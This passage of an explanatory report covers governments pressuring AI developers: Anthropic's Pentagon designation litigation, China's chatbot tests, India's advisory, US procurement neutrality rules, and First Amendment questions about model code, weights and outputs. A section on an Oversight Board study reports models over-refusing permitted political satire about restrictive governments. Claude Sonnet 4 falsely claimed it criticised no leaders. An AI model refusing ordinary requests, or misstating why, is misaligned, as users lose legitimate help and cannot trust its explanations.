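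- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth had to consider these and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. He sent six identical letters that discussed none of them.

Lin also compared the official reasons with what officials did. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos. This conduct is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, although a government may sometimes need a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

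The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before the designation. Lin relied partly on *Hesai*, an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself said the Pentagon should have let a company respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". She saw no emergency that justified skipping this step, especially since Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards.

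Lin's August ruling gave Anthropic most of what it asked for, including a permanent injunction. She rejected its separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon could always have addressed its concern by no longer buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The government replied that ordinary procurement rules wouldn't keep Claude out of its subcontractors' work. That concern is fair, but Michael didn't mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with suspended or debarred companies.

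On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a different result.

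Future developers can draw mixed lessons from the litigation. Lin blocked the measures before her in 17 days, so a court can act quickly even when officials cite security. But the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the other petition and left the exclusion in force throughout. Because the two laws overlapped, winning one case didn't end the exclusion.

Anthropic had unusually good evidence of motive because Trump and Hegseth expressed their hostility publicly. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, treats both the weak security case and the hostile posts as serious problems. A more careful official would leave out the insults and cite a failed safety test. The developer would then have little evidence to show a judge unless the law required written reasons and an independent assessment. A narrow definition would help even more, because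 a court can enforce it without proof of the official's motive, as Henderson would have done.

### Investigations without a threshold

A government can also pressure a developer by investigating it. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

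The FTC's power doesn't depend on a model's size or abilities. The agency can examine "unfair or deceptive" practices in most kinds of business, and the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that it may investigate merely to assure itself that a company is complying with the law. This broad power is useful because the agency often can't tell whether a company misled its customers until it has seen the documents. But answering demands for documents is expensive even for an innocent company, and Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

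These facts don't show a bad motive. Customers rely on what AI companies tell them about safety and privacy. The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the Pentagon just as Anthropic's negotiations with it collapsed. A retaliation claim would need evidence that the FTC chose its targets because of their speech, such as a record of pursuing critics while ignoring similar incidents at friendlier companies.

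## Have governments used AI rules to control what models say?

Several governments have, with very different degrees of force. China tests public chatbots' answers about politics before launch. India briefly told companies to get permission to offer unreliable models, about a week after a chatbot gave an unflattering answer about the country's prime minister. The US government sets conditions on the political content of the models it buys. A US state attorney general has also investigated companies whose chatbots ranked President Trump last.

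The pressure on a developer depends on what it loses by refusing. A developer that refuses a condition for release may be unable to offer the model to the public at all. One that refuses a condition for selling to the state loses a very large customer but can still sell the same model to everyone else. An investigation brings legal costs and the threat of penalties, though it doesn't ban anything at first.

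### China's exam for chatbots

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures took effect that August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company or university uses only internally. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that, among other things, incites subversion of state power, harms the national image or undermines social stability.

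A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which describes almost any public chatbot, must also undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Companies that run their own models file with the Cyberspace Administration, while those that build an app on a model already on file complete a simpler registration with a local office. The Administration reported that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024. As part of the filing process, officials test the models and can reject them. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that his firm failed its first review without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed months later.

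The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025, describes how to test a model and lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations (such as stealing trade secrets), harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider must build three question banks and update them at least monthly.

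| What the test measures | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In the first test, people check the answers to one sample and software checks the answers to another, and the model must reach 90 percent on both. The last test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse every political question. The question bank for that test must include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to answer nearly all of them, but the first test penalises answers that harm the national image.

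These figures make the standard a numerical threshold for speech, but a precise pass mark doesn't remove officials' discretion. Someone still has to decide whether each answer "undermines social stability". The mix of questions matters as well. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the eight political risks, or 400 in a bank of 2,000. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to half of the political questions and to none of the others:

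With 400 political questions: 1 − (200 / 2,000) = 90%, a pass

With 1,000 political questions: 1 − (500 / 2,000) = 75%, a fail

Both test banks satisfy the standard. The provider normally writes its own, but an official who tests the same model with a different bank can get the opposite result.

The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company can't meet it just by adding a filter. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights when developers release them. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so people abroad who download these models get some of that discipline too, though they can remove it by retraining.

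The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because, according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it. The English translation's editors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

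Some of the 31 risks, such as the promotion of terrorism and the exposure of personal information, would worry any government. But the list doesn't include biological weapons or cyberattacks, the dangers that led other governments to set capability thresholds.

### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini answered that critics had accused him of policies that some experts called fascist. The answer spread on social media alongside Gemini's much more cautious replies to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code. Google replied that Gemini wasn't always reliable on current events and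 politics.

On March 1, the ministry sent large platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The platforms also had to label such models as fallible and make sure they didn't threaten the integrity of elections. The ministry didn't define either term or publish a test. Since every chatbot makes mistakes, officials could have called any of them unreliable.

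Start-ups and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar said on March 4 that the permission requirement applied only to large platforms. A revised advisory on March 15 dropped the requirement but kept the labels. The original was probably not legally binding, because a ministry can't create a licence by announcing one in an advisory. But it invoked the rules that protect platforms from liability for what their users post, so ignoring it would have been risky for a company.

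The timing strongly suggests that the Gemini answer influenced the advisory. It was probably not the only reason, because a general election was weeks away and the ministry had been warning platforms about deepfakes for months. The quick reversal shows that public criticism can restrain a government, at least when a rule is public and affects many companies.

### What the "woke AI" order requires

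President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only those large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that comply with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking** means that a model gives truthful answers to factual questions, prioritises "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledges uncertainty.
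- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

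The order begins with real failures, such as a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. A government has good reason to avoid a tool that distorts history, and it shouldn't want a benefits office to use a chatbot that favours one party. The order also acknowledges that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market.

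But the only ideology the order names is one the president opposes. Trump also hoped to influence more than federal purchasing. At the signing, he urged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A developer that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for all customers than to maintain a separate federal version.

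The White House Office of Management and Budget applied the order mildly. Its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the model's standing instructions and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't prohibit agencies from buying any particular model.

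Individual agencies have turned the principles into contract terms, some of which are tougher. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains a clause under which a model's default answers may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Vendors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible. For example, a tester might ask a model for a joke about a Democratic senator, then for one about a Republican senator, and compare the two. If a vendor doesn't correct a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or terminate the contract. The clause doesn't apply to the department's management and operating contracts, the kind under which outside organisations run its national laboratories.

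The department's language is more balanced than the president's because it protects every party and viewpoint. But it doesn't set a pass mark, and its two principles can conflict. For example, an accurate answer about who won the 2020 presidential election disadvantages the view that someone else won. An official who holds that view could call the answer biased, while another could defend it by citing the truth-seeking principle.

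The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, went through several drafts of its own clause. An early one would have required models to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", much like the condition Anthropic refused to accept from the Pentagon. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, reports that GSA dropped this demand. In August, EPIC and three other groups asked GSA to remove the neutrality principles. They objected that the draft let the government use its own benchmarks to judge whether models complied with undefined terms, so an administration could push developers towards its political goals by threatening to terminate their contracts. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that criticised the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

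GSA softened some of its terms in the final clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA also capped what a vendor pays for removing a model at 25 percent of the order's value.

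In other respects the clause gives officials more freedom. They may test a model for safety, truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can add their own criteria. The June draft let them suspend a model until the vendor fixed its performance problems, but the final version lets them suspend it "at any time". According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause takes effect on October 19, 2026, and doesn't cover models a contractor uses only in its internal systems.

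The order has produced a lot of paperwork and some broad powers. The public record doesn't show that an agency has used those powers to drop a model because of its political answers. Trump's ban on Anthropic, which he called "woke", followed a dispute over military use and didn't rely on this order.

### Investigating a chatbot's opinions

On July 9, 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about an experiment in which a conservative website asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Trump last, and one refused to answer. Bailey argued that these responses ignored Trump's record of support for Israel and might amount to deception under Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded internal documents on how the companies choose or suppress information to produce a "deliberately curated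 response". He also suggested that such companies might lose the federal legal protection that websites have for material supplied by others.

Such an inquiry can be reasonable, because customers have a legitimate complaint if a company advertises its chatbot as impartial but secretly programs it to disparage one party. But Bailey had very weak evidence of deception. A ranking of presidents is a matter of opinion, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. He even wrote to Microsoft, whose Copilot was reportedly the chatbot that declined to rank anyone. His letters didn't ban any answer, but the companies learned from them that an unflattering ranking could lead to a demand for their internal records. Bailey left for the FBI that September.

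The Federal Trade Commission has since adopted a similar theory. In July 2026, it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to "surreptitiously" produce "ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers, according to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026). Calvert considers the premise speculative. The proposal is narrower than Bailey's theory because it covers only secret distortions of factual answers, but the commission would still have to decide which answers are distorted and whether the motive was ideological.

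### Do chatbots spread other countries' speech laws?

Calvert contrasts the commission's worry with evidence of a different problem, published the same month. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examines whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish their critics. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money through a trust that Meta funded. Board member Nic Suzor led the research with staff members Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver.

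Researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. The requests covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers chose four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They made seven requests about each target, including a protest flyer, a satirical limerick and a yes-or-no opinion, and made each request five times. Technical failures reduced the planned 14,000 responses to 13,524.

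On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and limericks criticising the restrictive governments, compared with 14 percent for the others. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 59 and 16 percent. It made flyers against Trump and King Charles all five times it was asked, but never made one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king. It sometimes explained its refusals by saying that it didn't criticise any political leader, which was untrue. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of the requests about the restrictive governments and none about the others, while Grok 4 Fast refused no requests.

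The models refused to give an opinion 41 percent of the time for both groups of governments. They also refused almost all requests for material involving violence, whichever country it concerned. When they did give opinions, they were less likely to recommend either supporting or protesting against a restrictive government than a freer one. Of 232 responses that advised against protesting against restrictive governments, 57 percent mentioned "risk", compared with 12 percent of the equivalent responses about freer places. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about the Chinese authorities were favourable.

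The gap in refusals is large, but the researchers couldn't determine its cause. A model that has learned to protect users might refuse to write a flyer against the Thai king because people go to prison for such flyers, even if no government asked for this. Refusals also don't always follow speech laws. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four free places. Sensitivity about China might explain that better than Taiwan's own laws.

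The study's design also limits its conclusions. All the questions were in English and came from an Australian internet address. The researchers reached the models through cloud services with extra filters turned off, so a person using the ordinary chatbot might get different results. The estimated odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive governments, but the range was wide, from about 3 to 27, partly because the sample was only ten deliberately chosen places.

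The figures for some individual models also conflict. In one passage, Gemini 3 Flash refuses no flyers or limericks, but a table on Taiwan gives it a refusal rate of 25 percent. There are similar conflicts for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and both DeepSeek models. A mix-up of model names in one of the two places would explain most of them. It wouldn't change the overall averages, which combine all ten models.

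The Associated Press story *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) describes another possible cause. A study by American university researchers, published in *Nature* in May, found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect models built in the United States. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that people don't generally consider China one. In Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. If the study's findings hold, a state that controls its press can affect foreign models without regulating AI.

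### How a danger threshold can become a content threshold

Suppose a law lets an agency hold back models that endanger public safety, and the dangers it lists include cyberattacks, misinformation and threats to social stability. The agency can test for cyberattacks by seeing whether the model can break into a test network. It can't test for misinformation without deciding which claims are true, including claims about the government. A model could fail a test for threats to social stability without saying anything false, because an accurate report about a failing bank or a police killing can lead to protests.

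The agency could then control speech without any change in the law by adding political questions to its test. Developers would train their models to pass, so users would get different answers and might never learn why.

China has a threshold of this kind, but officials created it by putting existing censorship rules into a new safety test, not by gradually expanding a test for danger to cover content. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compares an earlier draft of China's generative AI security standard with the country's existing rules for online content and finds that the prohibitions generally match. Treating censorship as part of safety is easier in Mandarin because *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials include political security in it.

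India offers better evidence that technical rules can drift toward controlling speech. "Under-tested" and "unreliable" sound like technical faults, but the ministry adopted those terms just after a minister had complained about a model's political answer. But the requirement to get permission lasted only two weeks, and the public record doesn't show that the ministry refused it to any model.

Critics have seen the same danger in Western rules. Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that governments and companies were using the word "safety" for misinformation and hate speech as well as for bioweapons and malware. He notes that Google's research on Gemini cited as authorities President Biden's 2023 order and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. The citations show that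 Google paid attention to official opinion, but not that officials caused Gemini's behaviour. None of the order's examples of dangerous abilities concerned a model's opinions.

The American thresholds adopted since then mostly concern physical and digital harm. California and New York define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and financial damage, and the federal review created in June 2026 covers only hacking. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader because it includes harm to "society as a whole". There is no public evidence that officials have used any of these thresholds to object to a model's opinions.

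In the United States, checks on safety and political content overlap most in federal purchasing. GSA's clause lets officials check for both in the same assessment, along with any other factor they choose. They can also suspend a model at any time, so a vendor might not find out whether its model failed because it was dangerous or because someone disliked its answers.

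## How far does US free-speech law protect AI models from licensing?

An American agency that blocked a chatbot's release because of the political opinions in its output would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The law is much less settled when the agency acts because a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a virus. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and lower courts have given different answers. Congress could probably require a licence to release the most dangerous models. But if judges treat any part of a model as speech, licensing officials would need clear criteria and, often, a deadline and close court supervision. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend.

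Judges may treat a model's source code, weights and outputs differently. Engineers write the source code to train and run the model, training produces the weights, and the running model produces the outputs. People who read the outputs may also have free-speech rights.

### Source code and the cryptography cases

The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when the US government controlled exports of encryption software as though it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or the academic paper describing the method, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

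Bernstein sued and won. On appeal, two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. They took no position on object code, the version a computer runs. They also objected that the licensing system let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, set no deadline once an application went to the president, and gave rejected applicants no meaningful review in court.

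The ruling never became binding precedent. The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and in January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules on publicly available encryption code. Rozenshtein describes a settlement that let Bernstein post his work, while Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, writes that the rehearing ended because the dispute was moot. Either way, the government avoided a final ruling by easing the restriction. In 2026, the Commerce Department similarly withdrew its export order a week after Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued.

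Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same controls because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court didn't strike down the controls, but it told the lower court to consider whether the government's reasons justified them.

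A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit treated code as speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

The newest appeals ruling gives programmers less protection. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who aren't licensed gun manufacturers. In February 2026 the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers code only when the use restricted by the law involves expressing ideas. A court must therefore examine what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. Judge Krause rejected the comparison between code and a musical score because code, unlike a score, can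 have a purely functional use, making something happen without expressing anything.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files were or how anyone used them to express ideas, and it had declined a chance to add those details. The court therefore never decided whether printable gun files are speech. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in September the justices told New Jersey to respond. They may still decline the case, but if they hear it, their decision could also determine how courts treat AI models.

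### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein thinks that weights are generally not speech. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but they use weights almost entirely to make a computer run a model. Even a skilled engineer can't learn much by reading the billions of numbers that make up the weights. He considers the objection that weights are scientific data, like the raw output of a seismograph, and answers that this isn't their main use. He makes an exception for someone who distributes weights to make a political point, such as opposition to AI regulation. But the government could still restrict that distribution for an important reason unrelated to the message.

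Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield joined Rozenshtein in defending California's SB 1047 before its veto. Their Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, adds that no human writes a model's weights, which come from an automated process. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classifies sharing weights as conduct.

Paradis (2024) makes the main argument on the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, regards the weights of a language model as data, not instructions. They encode a large collection of human writing, and engineers make editorial choices about what to include. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court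 said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to do it. Paradis sees no reason for the compilation to lose its protection once engineers turn it into weights.

He is right that being unreadable doesn't by itself rule out protection for model weights. Nobody can read the pits on a music CD, but a government couldn't ban the disc on that ground. The comparison fails beyond that point because a CD player always plays the song that somebody chose to record, while the same weights can produce a poem, a repaired program or a method of attacking a power station, depending on what the user asks for.

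Paradis's point about editorial choices is stronger, because a law against models trained on conservative newspapers would plainly target a viewpoint. But he also argues that laws aimed at a model's size, which would include a compute threshold, need the most demanding kind of judicial review. That goes too far, because a threshold of 10^26 operations applies regardless of the opinions in the training text.

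In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine each layer of an AI system separately and conclude that the First Amendment doesn't cover the hardware, probably covers the algorithms engineers write for training and running models, and probably doesn't cover the weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose foundations and fire exits are functional even though the building as a whole is also expressive. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the technical governance team that published the paper calls it a starting point for further work, because constitutional law is outside the team's expertise.

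The Third Circuit's approach also favours the government on weights. Like object code, weights mainly tell a machine what to do. A developer's best counterexample would be interpretability research, in which scientists study weights to learn how a model works and share them so that others can check the results. That argument could help a university that publishes a small model for study, but it would do less for a company that releases a frontier model for customers to run.

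### Are a model's answers speech?

Salib and colleagues think that a chatbot's outputs usually aren't any human's speech. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, which its engineers probably know nothing about, or name a favourite Beatle that neither the engineers nor the user would choose. Salib and colleagues classify a general model as a tool for expression, which gets some protection but less than speech itself. But they expect a court would strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government.

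Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, disagrees. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), he argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. His longer TechFreedom paper, *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), bases First Amendment protection on the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to editorial control. He urges both conservatives and liberals to imagine their political opponents deciding what AI can say.

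Mark and Scher take a position between these two. In their view, a person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is still speaking, even if the model's wording differs from what the person had in mind. They doubt that courts would recognise the model itself as a speaker, because corporations have speech rights on the grounds that they consist of people, and a model does not consist of people.

The editorial argument is strongest when developers deliberately shape an answer. If Anthropic trains Claude to decline a request for a racist joke, the refusal reflects a human decision, much as a newspaper's refusal to print one does. The argument is weaker when a model produces a hacking technique that nobody at the company anticipated. In a separate opinion in *NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that handing decisions to AI might weaken a company's claim to be expressing its own views.

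Courts have only begun to consider the issue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The case also concerned compensation for harm rather than a ban on releasing a model.

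### The right to receive information

Users' right to receive information may be a developer's best argument, because it doesn't require finding a human speaker behind each answer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The ruling rested on the American readers' First Amendment rights, whether or not the foreign publishers had any. Mark and Scher object that a listener can't turn a sound into speech, since a falling tree doesn't speak just because someone hears it. But the analogy is weak for a chatbot, because people ask it questions and understand its answers.

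Rozenshtein accepts that users' rights could sometimes protect weights indirectly. For example, a government can't ban a video game on the ground that its object code isn't speech, because people need the code to play. In 2024 he thought this would rarely matter for AI, because most people used closed models or reached a model through the cloud. That argument has weakened as open-weight models have spread. It also doesn't help the government when an order takes a closed model offline, as the June 2026 order did with Fable.

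Even so, users' rights probably wouldn't defeat a genuine security restriction. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed the law burdened free speech but accepted the government's concern about China collecting users' data. Users of a blocked AI model could also usually switch to another. Their rights would matter most if officials blocked a model because of the views in its output, or restricted so many models that people lost access to a whole kind of information.

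### How strong a reason does the government need?

If the First Amendment applies, the government's burden depends mainly on whether the law regulates content. Judges apply *strict scrutiny* to a content-based law, meaning one that singles out speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a law burdens speech for a reason unrelated to content, judges normally apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and its purpose.

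An AI safety law could count as regulating either what a model does or what its text is about, depending on how the agency tests the model. If an agency connects a model to a test network and checks whether it can take control of the computers, it is testing what the model does. But an agency that asks how to culture a dangerous virus and grades the written answer is judging text by its subject. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to prepare for both kinds of scrutiny.

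They think a law against releasing models that help people make biological weapons could survive even strict scrutiny. Their main authority is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let an American group be barred from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The government didn't have to prove that the lessons would lead to a particular attack. If it can forbid lessons in peacemaking to prevent indirect help to terrorists, it has a strong case for restricting detailed help with a pandemic weapon. But a release ban would also block the model's many harmless uses, so the government would have to explain why filters or limits on access wouldn't be enough.

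In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, Barthold says most current regulatory proposals would fail strict scrutiny. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI. These bans would restrict ordinary conversation, so their failure wouldn't show that a narrow rule about weapons or hacking would also fail.

Salib and colleagues expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to safety laws and think SB 1047 would have survived it. But they accept that a state would go too far if it rejected developers' safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet. The unbreakable guardrails that US officials reportedly wanted for Fable would come close to such a standard. Salib and colleagues add that a test can be lawful even if no developer can pass it yet, provided the danger is real,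 just as a state may ban fires in a dry year even if that temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The officials' purpose distinguishes a lawful test of this kind from a deliberately impossible one, but purpose is difficult to prove, as the retaliation cases over Anthropic's Pentagon designation showed.

Rules milder than licensing can also raise free-speech problems. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, and xAI challenged it as compelled speech. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, according to Lawfare. A developer might make a similar argument against having to publish a safety plan under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

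### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

A prior restraint is an official ban on expression before it happens. American courts dislike prior restraints more than penalties after publication, because a ban keeps the public from seeing the material and judging it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court recognised only narrow exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

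In 1971 the government tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American involvement in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three. Justice Potter Stewart accepted that some of the material shouldn't be public, but he wasn't convinced that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The decision shows that classification alone doesn't justify a ban on publication.

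The government had more success in 1979, when Judge Robert Warren blocked *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had worked it out from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Warren said the Pentagon Papers were different because they were historical, and reasoned that wrongly allowing the article to be published could endanger the right to life.

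The injunction lasted about six months. A newspaper then published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. No higher court ruled on Warren's decision, so it gives only weak support for restricting AI research. The case also shows that a ban on one publisher does little good once others can find the same information, and several AI companies are usually working on similar methods.

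### Research, training and release

Proposals to restrict AI often combine three activities that free-speech law would probably treat differently.

| Ban on | What the government stops | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | People explaining ideas to one another | Prior restraint, lawful only in extreme cases |
| Training a model | A company running a very large computation | Mostly conduct, with some risk of a speech claim |
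| Releasing a model | A company sharing weights or selling access | Unsettled, with limits on licensing officials if it counts as speech |

A scientific paper is speech even on Rozenshtein's narrow view of code. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a system for classifying private AI research as a classic prior restraint, because officials could enforce it only by stopping publication. In September 2025 they thought the government would struggle to prove direct and immediate harm, since nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The government has better evidence now, at least on hacking. But a paper on a more efficient training method could lead to an attack only after a developer used the method to build a model and released or lost control of that model, and someone then misused it. A paper containing a working attack on a hospital network would be much easier to restrict.

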